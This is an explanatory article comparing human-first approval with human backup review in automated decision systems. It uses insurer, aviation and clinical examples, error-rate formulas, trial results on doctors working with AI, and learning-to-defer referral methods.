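# Human review as a backup or as the first decision in automated systems: effects on safety, errors and accountability

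## What it means for a person to decide first or to act as backup

Organisations that let software make decisions about people or vehicles usually keep a human in the process, in one of two ways. In a human-first arrangement, no decision takes effect until a person has made or approved it. With a human backup, the machine's decision stands unless something prompts a person to step in and change it. People use "human review" and "human in the loop" for both arrangements, so an organisation can easily claim the merits of one while using the other.

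Suppose a doctor asks a health insurer to pay for an MRI scan of a patient's knee. The insurer's software finds no record of the six weeks of physiotherapy that the coverage rules require. In a human-first arrangement, the software recommends refusal and puts the file in a queue for a nurse who works for the insurer. The nurse may notice a physiotherapist's letter among the attachments before making the decision. The patient gets no answer until the nurse decides, so the answer is delayed if the nurse is ill.

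Now give the same insurer a human backup. Unless its own score marks the case as doubtful, the software refuses the scan within seconds and sends the letter. After that, a person comes in only if a supervisor happens to spot the refusal or the patient complains. The nurse's illness on Monday changes nothing for this patient, who has already had an answer, possibly a wrong one. (Some real insurers mix the two, letting software approve and keeping refusals for clinicians.)

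The two arrangements differ in what happens if the person does nothing. No decision takes effect when the person is meant to decide first, whereas the machine's decision takes effect when the person acts as backup.

The knee-scan software is an automated decision system in both versions of the story, with or without the nurse. The term covers more than artificial intelligence. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which tells federal departments when the country's rules apply, the test is whether a system assists or replaces human judgment, discretion or critical thought. Software that sorts applications by complexity, using its own criteria, meets that test. Software that rejects applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that age does not, since the rule leaves nothing to judge. The guide counts a decision as partly automated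 even when an officer makes the final call, as long as the system supplied a score, a summary or a recommendation. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, is just as broad and includes systems that run on fixed rules.

### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the two roles by what happens if the person does nothing. A person is "in the loop" if the process can never produce an effective output without her contribution. She is "on the loop" if the process produces its output whenever nobody outside it steps in, but she can prevent, change or override that output.

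The definitions concern everything the process could do, so a single case may not show which one applies. When a supervisor reverses the knee refusal, her action is necessary for that approval, just as the nurse's was in the human-first version. An auditor with only that file could not tell whether the person decided first or acted as backup. He would have to check whether letters went out on the files nobody touched.

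Engineers had long treated the human's role in automated systems as a matter of degree. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out ten levels of automation, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) printed a similar scale in *Chapter 3 Automation* (2003), part of its design standard. At level 1 the system offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers all the options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out an action once the user approves. At level 6 it gives the user a limited time to veto and then acts. From level 7 it acts first and informs the user afterwards, if at all, and at level 10 it runs with no human involvement.

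Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6 of that scale. If the user stays silent, the action goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5. This is the only one of the scale's nine steps that changes whether an action follows from silence. The FAA advised staying below that change for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, where automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option, which is level 4.

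In aviation, the pilot decides first under management by consent, where the automation cannot act until the pilot agrees, and acts as backup under management by exception, where the automation can start actions on its own. In *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred management by consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference moved towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when tasks were less critical. Any organisation with a long queue faces the same pressure to let the system act first, because requiring approval takes up somebody's attention in every case, including the easy ones.

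Medicine has the same distinction, but its labels are less helpful. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the billing codes that US doctors use, and in May 2026 its editorial panel accepted revisions to *CPT Appendix S*, which classifies AI software. The appendix divides "autonomous" software into three levels. At Level I, a clinician must use judgment to implement or reject the software's recommendation. At Level II, the clinician has a reasonable opportunity to stop the action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts managing the patient's care and continues unless a clinician intervenes. Only Level I requires a clinician to approve the action first, so a patient can't tell from the word "autonomous" whether a doctor had to agree.

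### Three ways to call a person in

A human backup does nothing until prompted. The prompt can come from the machine, someone monitoring it, or the person affected by the decision.

The first of these is referral, in which the system hands selected cases to a person and decides the rest itself. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of software agents built on language models, lists typical triggers, including sensitive data, irreversible operations and confidence below a threshold. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will refer unusual cases automatically, because it can register high uncertainty and still carry on if its designers gave it no way to defer. In the EDPS's example, a benefits system that finds income records conflicting with the claimant's declaration should alert an officer and, where necessary, transfer the case.

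In monitoring, a person watches the system at work and may stop or change what it does. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that to intervene, the person must understand the system well enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it. They rank detecting an error as more demanding than taking over when the machine fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Baum and Laux distinguish synchronous involvement, in which the person can still intervene before the output takes effect, from asynchronous involvement, which comes afterwards. For example, a supervisor who reviews the week's refusals on Friday can have the software adjusted, but only after the refusal letters have been sent.

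An appeal is a request by the affected person for a human to review a decision already made. It does not fit neatly into Baum and Laux's timing scheme, because it comes after the decision, like the Friday review, but reopens that one decision instead of adjusting the system for the future. Canada's directive requires departments to provide this kind of recourse. An appeal is also the only trigger that relies on someone outside the organisation, and the EDPS notes that this person may not know a machine was involved.

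### Counting the machine's errors

A backup can correct only the errors that reach it, as a few standard measures help to show. In a hypothetical month, the insurer receives 1,000 requests, 100 of which would fail the coverage rules on a full and careful reading. The software scores each request for how likely it is to fail, sends those at or above a chosen threshold to a clinician, and approves the rest.

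| | Request fails the rules | Request meets the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refers it to a clinician | 80 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 170 |
| Software approves it | 20 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a sound request that the software flags, and a false negative is a failing request that it lets through. Sensitivity is the share of failing requests that the software flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of sound requests that it leaves alone, here 810 out of 900, or 90%. Even at these rates, more than half of the flagged requests sent to the clinician (90 of 170) are sound, because sound requests outnumber failing ones nine to one.

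If the insurer lowered the threshold so that sensitivity rose to 95% and specificity dropped to 70%, the software would miss 5 failing requests instead of 20, but the clinician would have to review 365 requests instead of 170, and 270 of the 365 would be sound. The FAA describes the same tradeoff for cockpit and control-room alarms: a designer who puts minimising misses above everything else will usually get frequent false alarms, and users who meet too many of them start to ignore the alarm or turn it off. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so to reduce both, the insurer needs a score that better separates failing requests from sound ones.

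The clinician never sees the 20 false negatives, so she cannot correct them, and in this example no patient will appeal because the patients got their scans. In a human-first arrangement she would review all 1,000 files and have some chance of catching the 20, but with much less time for each file. The harm from errors also depends on which outcome the software controls. If the insurer had let it refuse the 170 flagged requests outright, the 90 false positives would be patients wrongly denied a scan.

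### Cases that strain the definitions

According to Baum and Laux, whether the insurer in the table has a human-first arrangement or a human backup depends on which process one picks out. For the 170 referred requests the clinician is a gate, while no person reviews the other 830. Over the whole month this is a human backup, since most decisions take effect without anyone's review. The insurer could truthfully say that a clinician reviews every refusal, but not that a clinician reviews every decision. Within the clinician's queue, her role again depends on what happens if she does nothing. She is a gate if a referred request waits until she gets to it, but a switch with a deadline if the software's provisional answer goes out after 48 hours regardless.

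One machine can also give the same person several roles. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change (a gate), steers around traffic jams unless she overrides it (a switch), and brakes by itself in an emergency. The braking happens too fast for her to correct. She may be able to set its sensitivity beforehand, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory involvement, but that only affects future braking in general and cannot correct a mistaken stop already under way. Emergency braking hardly counts as level 6 with a very short veto window, because no human could use the veto in time. The word "reasonable" in the AMA's Level II matters for the same reason.

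The mandatory signature is a harder case because the definition clearly makes it human-first, at least formally, and that looks wrong. Suppose a reviewer must sign every refusal letter before it goes out, but signs each one in a few seconds without opening the file. Patients would get the same decisions without her. This is nominal review, or rubber-stamping, in which a person formally approves decisions without judging them.

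Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use a different test and classify the case differently. They model the system as a computation that pauses to consult a person, and they count the consultation as real only if the person's answer can change the output. The power to halt the process is not enough. A reviewer who can only release or hold back the software's refusal is therefore doing what they call trivial monitoring, even though nothing goes out without her approval. They accept that stopping a bad output is still a crucial safety role. If she can choose between approving, refusing and asking for more records, the consultation is real. An inspector could check which options her screen gives her, but neither definition covers whether she thinks before picking one.

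Baum and Laux reserve the word "oversight" for switches, where someone is systematically prepared and positioned to monitor a process and intervene. Under this definition, clicking "approve" all day does not make a person an overseer. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies the distinction and concludes that a gate where approval is routine provides no oversight. That conclusion depends partly on how oversight is defined, since a gatekeeper who reads each file will stop bad decisions whether or not she is called an overseer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval of each decision as the strongest form of control, but also the slowest, and one that degrades into rubber-stamping as volume rises.

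The EDPS therefore says that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is operating autonomously. It cites Durham Constabulary, an English police force that in 2017 began using software to grade suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation and frequently followed the grade. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence that officers were deferring to the software, since officers judging for themselves would also often agree with a tool that was usually right. The presumption still seems sensible, because it leaves the organisation to show that its officers made their own judgements.

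People who formally make a decision can also leave it to the machine in practice, even when they are trying to judge its proposals. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descent scenarios under management by consent, in which the automation could not act without their agreement. In each scenario, either the air traffic controller's clearance combined incompatible goals or the automation carried out the clearance inappropriately. The pilots often failed to detect the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the proposed action through. They did particularly badly when the automation was at fault, and worst when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute the failures to poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next.

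## The argument that a human backup makes an automated system safer

The usual defence of a human backup is that machines make mistakes and a person will be there to fix them. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study were there, had to consent to every action, and still let bad ones through. A human backup makes a system safer than the machine alone only if four premises hold:

1. Enough of the machine's errors reach a person.
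2. The person recognises them as errors.
3. The correction takes effect before the harm.
4. The person does not spoil as many right decisions as he or she repairs wrong ones.

Suppose an insurer's software wrongly refuses a patient's knee scan. For a human backup to correct the error, either the software's low confidence or the patient's complaint must bring the refusal to a nurse. She must find the physiotherapist's letter and see that it satisfies the rule, and her approval must arrive before the patient gives up or pays for the scan himself. For the backup to reduce errors overall, she must also not approve just as many requests that the software was right to refuse. People easily forget this last condition because a reviewer who overturns a sound decision believes she is correcting an error, and it is usually recorded as a correction.

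### Counting repairs and new errors

The premises fit into one formula. Let e be the machine's error rate. A share r of its errors reaches a person, who recognises a share d of those (the catch rate). Of the errors she recognises, she corrects a share f before they do harm. She also reviews a share q of the machine's right decisions, and wrongly overturns a share w of the ones she reviews. The share of all decisions that end up wrong is then:

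e(1 − rdf) + (1 − e)qw

The first term is the machine's errors that survive, and the second is the errors that the backup adds.

In a hypothetical example, a machine makes 100,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 2,000 errors. A reviewer sees 60% of these errors (1,200), recognises 70% of the ones she sees (840), and corrects 90% of those in time (756). She also reviews 20% of the 98,000 correct decisions (19,600) and wrongly overturns 2% of those, adding 392 errors. The system ends up with 1,636 errors, compared with 2,000 for the machine alone.

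So this backup helps, but by less than its 756 repairs would suggest, and small changes can reverse the result.

| Invented scenario | Machine's errors | Repaired | Added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2,000 | 756 | 392 | 1,636 |
| Reviewer wrongly overturns 5% of right decisions, not 2% | 2,000 | 756 | 980 | 2,224 |
| Reviewer recognises 30% of errors, not 70% | 2,000 | 324 | 392 | 2,068 |
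| Machine errs on 1% of decisions, not 2% | 1,000 | 378 | 396 | 1,018 |

The backup does net harm if w rises above about 3.9%, so a reviewer who overturns one sound decision in 25 makes the system worse. It also does net harm if d falls below about 36%. An organisation that counts only its reviewers' successful corrections would not notice either problem.

In the last row, the reviewer is as good as before, but the machine has improved, so she has fewer errors to correct and slightly more right decisions to spoil. With the other figures fixed, the backup introduces more errors than it corrects once the machine's error rate falls below about 1.05%. A software update can therefore make a useful backup harmful without any change in the reviewers' work, although a better machine might also refer fewer sound cases, which would lower q and restore some of the benefit.

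The formula gives every error the same weight, though errors are rarely equally harmful. If each error the reviewer in the first row repaired would have done five times the harm of each one she added, she could wrongly overturn up to about 19% of the right decisions she reviews before the backup did net harm. The formula also leaves out the cost of reviewing 20,800 files and any delay to the people waiting for an answer.

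The machine's accuracy does not determine r either. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audits, which asked questions such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Two of the agents were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to bring the whole system to 76% reliability, clinicians had to review 39.2% of the first agent's cases and only 29.6% of the second's. Chatrath and colleagues point out that an agent that is right 80% of the time may or may not be fit to use, depending on whether its errors can be identified and sent to a person.

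### Errors that person and machine share

Testing reviewers on an ordinary sample of files may not give an accurate estimate of d, because the files the machine gets wrong are not typical, and whatever caused the machine's error may also mislead the reviewer.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single fault defeats two protections at once. Suppose the clinic forgot to attach the physiotherapist's letter. The software finds no record of physiotherapy and refuses the scan. The nurse's review adds nothing, because she checks the same incomplete file and upholds the refusal. A phone call to the clinic would have been an independent check.

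The effect can be large. If the nurse, judging alone, errs on 10% of all requests and her errors are independent of the software's, she would also err on 10% of its 2,000 mistakes, and both would be wrong in 200 cases. If the software's mistakes come mostly from misleading files, she might err on half of those 2,000 cases, and both would be wrong in 1,000. Her overall accuracy could still be 90%, so someone who tested her on ordinary files would expect her to catch about 90% of the software's mistakes, when she would actually catch 50%.

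A second opinion can also lose its independence because the second judge sees the first one's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave clinicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. In one group the AI gave its diagnoses first. In the other the clinician entered hers first, and the AI was then supposed to analyse the case independently. When the researchers checked 58 of the cases afterwards, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 3% of cases where the AI had gone first, and in 48% where it had gone second. The sample is small and the analysis was an afterthought, but the gap is hard to put down to chance. Here the software was following the person. (People also follow software, which is automation bias.)

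But people and machines don't always make the same errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that people and AI models made systematically different mistakes, so groups containing several of each gave the most reliable diagnoses. Similarly, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) found that teams combining models from different companies did better than a single company's models reviewing their own work. Both findings come from written cases in which everyone reads the same text, so they are good evidence about differences in reasoning but provide little evidence about what happens when the patient's file is wrong.

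### How much credit engineers give an operator

Chemical plants and refineries also rely on human backups. When an alarm sounds, an operator has to act before a tank overflows or a vessel bursts. Safety engineers express this protection as a risk reduction factor. A factor of 10 means that the operator's response fails to prevent the accident about one in ten times it is needed.

Engineers customarily assume that an operator answering an alarm reduces risk by a factor of no more than 10. Current guidance from the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), allows higher claims but classifies them differently. Under this guidance, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, the alarm and the operator's response count as a "low integrity" safety function up to a factor of 10. If a company claims more than 10, the whole arrangement counts as a safety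 instrumented system, the same class as automatic shutdown equipment. The relevant standard, BS EN 61511, allows an operator to be part of such a system. HSE does not specify how reliable any particular operator is, and says that assessing this takes expertise.

Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, process engineers writing for the International Society of Automation, put the maximum at 100, for a well-designed alarm with its own separate display, but say that plants find this hard to achieve. They also say the operator may deserve no credit if alarms average more than 12 an hour, if more than 5% of the time is spent in an alarm "flood" (more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes), or if nobody monitors how the alarms perform. False alarms, which the FAA also warns about, can reduce the operator's response towards zero as their share rises towards 50%.

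By this measure, the backup in the invented example is weak. It repairs 37.8% of the machine's errors, a risk reduction factor of only 1.6, even before counting the errors it adds. A factor of 10 would require r, d and f to each be about 97%. Plants have an advantage because a pressure alarm responds to a gauge that measures pressure, whereas an insurer has no gauge for wrongful refusals and must rely on the software's own score or a patient's complaint.

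The false-alarm problem also applies to the reviewer, at least in part. In the example, 94% of the files she opens contain a correct decision, so she too learns from experience that most of what she checks is fine. But she is less likely to ignore a file than an operator is to ignore a horn, because reading files is her job.

### The argument for letting a person decide first

Many professional bodies reject the backup arrangement for serious decisions. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). A human-first arrangement has an advantage on two of the four premises. Every machine error reaches a person, and the decision cannot cause harm before that person makes it, so r and f are both 100%.

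The argument holds only if the person judges independently of the machine, has enough time for each case, and is better than the machine.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine overall can still help if she overturns its wrong decisions and leaves the correct ones alone. When a person reviews everything, q is 100%, and she reduces errors only if ed is greater than (1 − e)w. If the machine errs on 2% of decisions, she must be more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one. The reviewer in the example is only 35 times as likely, since she overturns 70% of wrong decisions and 2% of correct ones. If she reviews all 100,000 decisions, she corrects 1,400 errors but adds 1,960, leaving 2,560, compared with 2,000 for the machine alone.

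The same reviewer did help as a backup. There she needed a ratio of only about 18, because errors were more common among the referred files. She would also have had more time for each file, since reviewing every file would give the same staff nearly five times as many. The shortage of time gets worse if she has to work through each case independently before seeing the machine's answer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who did this took an average of 688 seconds a case, against 631 for those who saw the AI's answer first, although the difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

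A better argument for having a person decide every case is that the machine might suddenly get much worse. Suppose a faulty update raises its error rate from 2% to 30%, and the reviewer performs as before. With a human backup, 18,940 errors would remain in 100,000 cases, compared with 10,400 if a person decided every case. The backup figure may be too low, because it assumes that the faulty software still refers 60% of its errors to the reviewer. A person who decides every case doesn't depend on these referrals. Whether this protection justifies a higher error rate on ordinary days depends on how likely such a fault is and how quickly the organisation would notice it by other means.

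### Whether people and AI do better together

What some call a fundamental theorem of medical informatics holds that a person and a computer together will outperform either alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, notes that recent results contradict this, because AI alone can outperform people who have access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks.

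Researchers had found signs of this before the current generation of models. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, humans and AI together did better than humans alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone. MIT Sloan, the business school where Malone works, says that combinations were more promising for creating content.

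*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks this average down by whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. The formula helps to explain the second result. A more accurate machine leaves fewer errors to repair, so a reviewer has to be better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones to avoid making the results worse.

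Several trials have since compared doctors, doctors with AI, and AI alone. The table begins with a 2024 trial of GPT-4 by Goh and colleagues. Its disappointing result for doctors with AI prompted Everett and colleagues' work. The other trial in the table, *RareLens* (2026), tested an AI system for rare diseases and counted how often each group got a case right from end to end. The scores measure different things, so they can be compared only within a row.

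| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (doctor first) | 87% |
| RareLens | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

AI alone scored highest in all three. Everett and colleagues tested 70 clinicians using the same cases and scoring scheme as the 2024 trial, but their version of GPT-4 also compared the clinician's reasoning with its own and highlighted disagreements. The gap between clinicians with AI and AI alone was no longer statistically significant. Everett and colleagues attribute this change to the design of the collaboration, since AI alone scored about the same in both trials. That is plausible, but the clinicians and graders were different, and a trial of this size could easily miss a small gap.

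The rare-disease result counts more heavily against the argument for having a human decide first. The doctors read the whole case and committed to an assessment before they saw the AI's output, so their first judgment was independent. Seeing the output then helped them a great deal, but they still had fewer than half as many successes as the AI alone. Independent judgment is of limited use when the person with the final say is much less accurate than the AI and can't tell when to defer to it.

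Judging first doesn't guarantee that doctors will keep a correct answer. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), some physicians reached the right diagnosis on their own and then abandoned it for a wrong AI suggestion. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 clinical studies and found a greater benefit when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output at the same time, though the teams rarely achieved the full benefit of combining human and AI strengths.

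In a revised version of their study, Wu and colleagues asked 101 US physicians to write management plans for cases that generalists had sent to specialists, with and without access to GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model. Access to AI improved the plans, but they still scored below those of many AI systems alone. The physicians often left out appropriate recommendations that the AI had given them. Adding all of its recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians or the AI achieved. So the physicians and the AI had different strengths, but the physicians failed to make use of them. The scoring probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it penalised plans for not explicitly stating appropriate actions, some of which a busy doctor may take for granted.

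The models are still not safe to use without human review. In the same study, the recommendations of individual models could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, mostly because they left out something important.

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in JAMA in August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, putting a person in or on the loop is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), their reasons are that doctors tend to override advice that is better than their own judgement and lose skill by relying on AI. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030. Neal Khosla runs an AI clinic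 company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

They concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations. They also make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors, as epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes. Sumant Ranji, a physician and one of Wu's co-authors, objects that better performance on a task need not mean better care. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he points to a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics where an AI support tool improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce treatment failures. The trial didn't test AI working alone, so it can't show that doctors should keep making the final decision, but it gives a reason to doubt that a lead of several points on written cases would translate into better health for patients.

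Evidence from working hospitals is scarcer and less clear-cut. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with 84% of the software's flags. Some rejected half of the flags they saw and others almost none, so an average w or d for the whole department would describe few of them well.

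The radiologists diagnosed a clot in about 3% of the cases where the software found none. In 54% of the follow-up scans after these overrides, the radiologist and the software agreed within 30 days that there was no clot. This suggests that some overrides were mistaken, but treatment may have dissolved some clots before the second scan, and patients who were scanned again may not be typical. Even if half the overrides were wrong, they might have been worth making, since a missed clot can kill and a false diagnosis usually means unnecessary treatment.

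In all of these trials and in the hospital study, a doctor had the final word on every case, so they are evidence about human-first arrangements. A doctor serving as a backup needs to do better than the machine on the cases that reach her. A machine that beats doctors on average may still do worse than they do on cases where its confidence is low, and the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' data would favour involving a person in those cases. Trials in breast screening have tested arrangements closer to a backup, and their results depend heavily on which scans the software leaves to the radiologists.

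## How a system chooses which cases to hand to a person

The first premise of the argument for a human backup is that enough of the software's errors reach a person. In a referral system, that depends mostly on how well the software's score separates its wrong answers from its right ones.

### From a score to a queue

Suppose the insurer's software recommends refusing a knee scan. It also produces a score, say 0.93, meant to express how likely the recommendation is to be right. Many kinds of model produce such a score by default. For those that don't, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes substitutes, such as running several models on the same case and measuring how much they disagree.

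A raw score of 0.93 may not mean a 93% chance of being right. A score is calibrated if about 93% of the answers scored 0.93 turn out to be right. Engineers test this on past cases with known outcomes. If only 85% of the answers scored 0.93 were right, engineers can fit a correction that turns 0.93 into 0.85.

The insurer then sets a threshold, say 0.90. The corrected score of 0.85 falls below it, so the software holds back the refusal and puts the file in a nurse's queue. If the score had been 0.95, the software would have sent the refusal letter. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the error-reject curve, which plots the share of files referred against the error rate among the rest, as a common way to judge such systems.

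If the insurer only wants a nurse to read the most doubtful tenth of its files, the scores only have to rank the files correctly. To decide whether a tenth is the right amount, the insurer also needs accurate probabilities and rough estimates of what errors and reviews cost.

### When a referral is worth its cost

The idea of weighing errors against referrals goes back to Chow (1957), who gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings in his work on machines that recognise printed characters. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the best possible rule for rejecting a case. In its usual form, the rule assigns a fixed penalty to each rejection. For a human backup, that penalty includes both the reviewer's time and the reviewer's own mistakes.

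Let m be the machine's chance of being wrong on a particular case, and h the person's chance of being wrong on the same case. An error costs C whoever makes it, and a review costs R. Leaving the case to the machine costs mC on average, while referring it costs R + hC. Referral is therefore the cheaper choice when

mC > R + hC, which is the same as m > h + R/C

If an error costs 100 and a review costs 2, R/C is 2%. The insurer should then refer a case when the machine's chance of error is above 7% if the nurse errs on 5% of such cases, or above 22% if the nurse errs on 20%. If the machine has a 10% chance of being wrong on a file, leaving its decision alone costs 10 on average. Referring the file to the first nurse would lower the average cost to 7, but referring it to the second would raise it to 22.

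The reviewer's accuracy matters much more than the cost of her time. Doubling the cost of a review raises the first nurse's threshold from 7% to 9%, whereas replacing her with the second nurse raises it by 15 points. An insurer that hires cheaper, less careful reviewers should therefore send them fewer cases.

In the formula, h is the person's chance of error on this particular case, which may be far from her average. She and the software may both have a 30% chance of error on the file with the missing physiotherapist's letter. Referring that file would then cost 2 without making an error less likely, even though its score makes it look like an obvious case to refer.

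Under Chow's rule, a score has to be accurate only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection that carries a fifth of the penalty for an error. The machine should then keep any answer that is more than 80% likely to be right, and it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows the penalty for a rejection to vary from case to case, so an urgent request could have a different threshold from a routine one.

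Near the threshold, though, inaccurate probabilities lead to wrong referral decisions. If the software estimates its chance of error on a file at 3% when it is really 12%, the file stays with the machine at an average cost of 12, although the first nurse could have handled it for 7. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each possible answer. Hendrickx and colleagues also advise against applying the rule directly to estimated scores, which include nearly all scores used in practice. They prefer setting the threshold from measured error rates.

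### Learning where people do better

A machine's confidence score carries no information about how likely the human reviewer is to be right. In learning to defer, researchers train the referral rule on the person's performance as well. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) does this by adding "hand it to the expert" to the software's list of possible answers. During training, the software always earns credit for the correct answer, and it also earns credit for handing over a case that the expert got right. Ideally, the resulting rule refers a case whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the machine. This rule treats reviews as free, but the framework can include a charge for each one.

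They also show why adding a referral rule to finished software can fail. In their constructed example, the expert judges the larger of two groups perfectly, and the software can learn only a simple rule. If engineers first train the software on everyone, its rule will be a compromise that suits neither group. If they train it together with the referral rule, it can specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. The researchers expect joint training to help most when data are scarce or the model is simple. An insurer might still reject this arrangement because it sends most cases to the expert.

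Each training case needs the file as the software sees it, the correct answer and the expert's own decision. Expert decisions are expensive to collect, and those made after seeing the software's recommendation don't show how the experts judge alone. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) trains a single model of the whole team, with the reviewer's identity as an input, so it needs only one reviewer's decision per case.

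*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reports that about 50 labelled cases per expert were enough to close most of the gap to a system with complete data, but the method is sensitive to mistakes in those labels. A nurse who errs on 5% of files would make two or three errors in 50 cases, which is very little evidence of which kinds of file she gets wrong.

Correct answers are also hard to get. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models a system that gets no feedback on whether the machine answers it accepts were right. An insurer in that position learns almost only from the cases it refers, unless it audits some of the others at random. Reviewers may also get better or worse over time, so a rule trained on last year's nurses may send this year's nurses the wrong files. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses this problem.

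Letting either the person or the machine decide a case alone can waste information. In an artificial task in *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), the machine has one of two relevant facts and the expert has the other. Neither can reliably work out the answer, and even an ideal rule for choosing between them falls short because neither has both facts. A nurse who receives the software's reasons along with the file could combine both sources of information, but might also follow the software when it is wrong.

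Dividing cases well between people and software can produce fewer errors than either makes alone. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) tested this with retinal photographs used to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm 4%, but the best split between them reduced this to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images but erred far more often than average on a small set.

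Part of the gain came from freeing doctors' time. If the algorithm takes half the images, twice as many doctors can look at each of the others. Raghu and colleagues could calculate this effect because several doctors had already graded each image. The calculation holds only if a clinic spends the saved time on the harder images instead of cutting staff.

### How the number of reviewers sets the threshold

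Raghu and colleagues assume a fixed budget of human effort and no price per review. Most organisations face the same limit, because they can't hire more reviewers whenever doubtful cases pile up.

The cost rule might put the insurer's threshold at a 7% chance of error, with 3,000 files a week above it, when the nurses can read only 1,000. To keep the queue from growing, the insurer would raise the threshold until only 1,000 files qualified, perhaps at 15%. The software would then decide files on which it has a 14% chance of being wrong, at twice the average cost of referring them. By the formula, a 15% threshold would be right only if each review cost 10, five times its real cost. A manager can use this calculation to show what the shortage of reviewers is costing.

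### Errors that never reach the queue

Even when a system's confidence scores are perfectly calibrated, some of its errors will go unreviewed. In the earlier example of 100,000 decisions, the machine made 2,000 errors, and 800 of them were among the 79,200 decisions that nobody reviewed. The error rate in that group was about 1%, so a calibrated score could correctly give every decision in it 99% confidence, and reviewers would still never see 40% of the machine's errors. When most cases are easy, even a low error rate among them can produce a large share of all errors.

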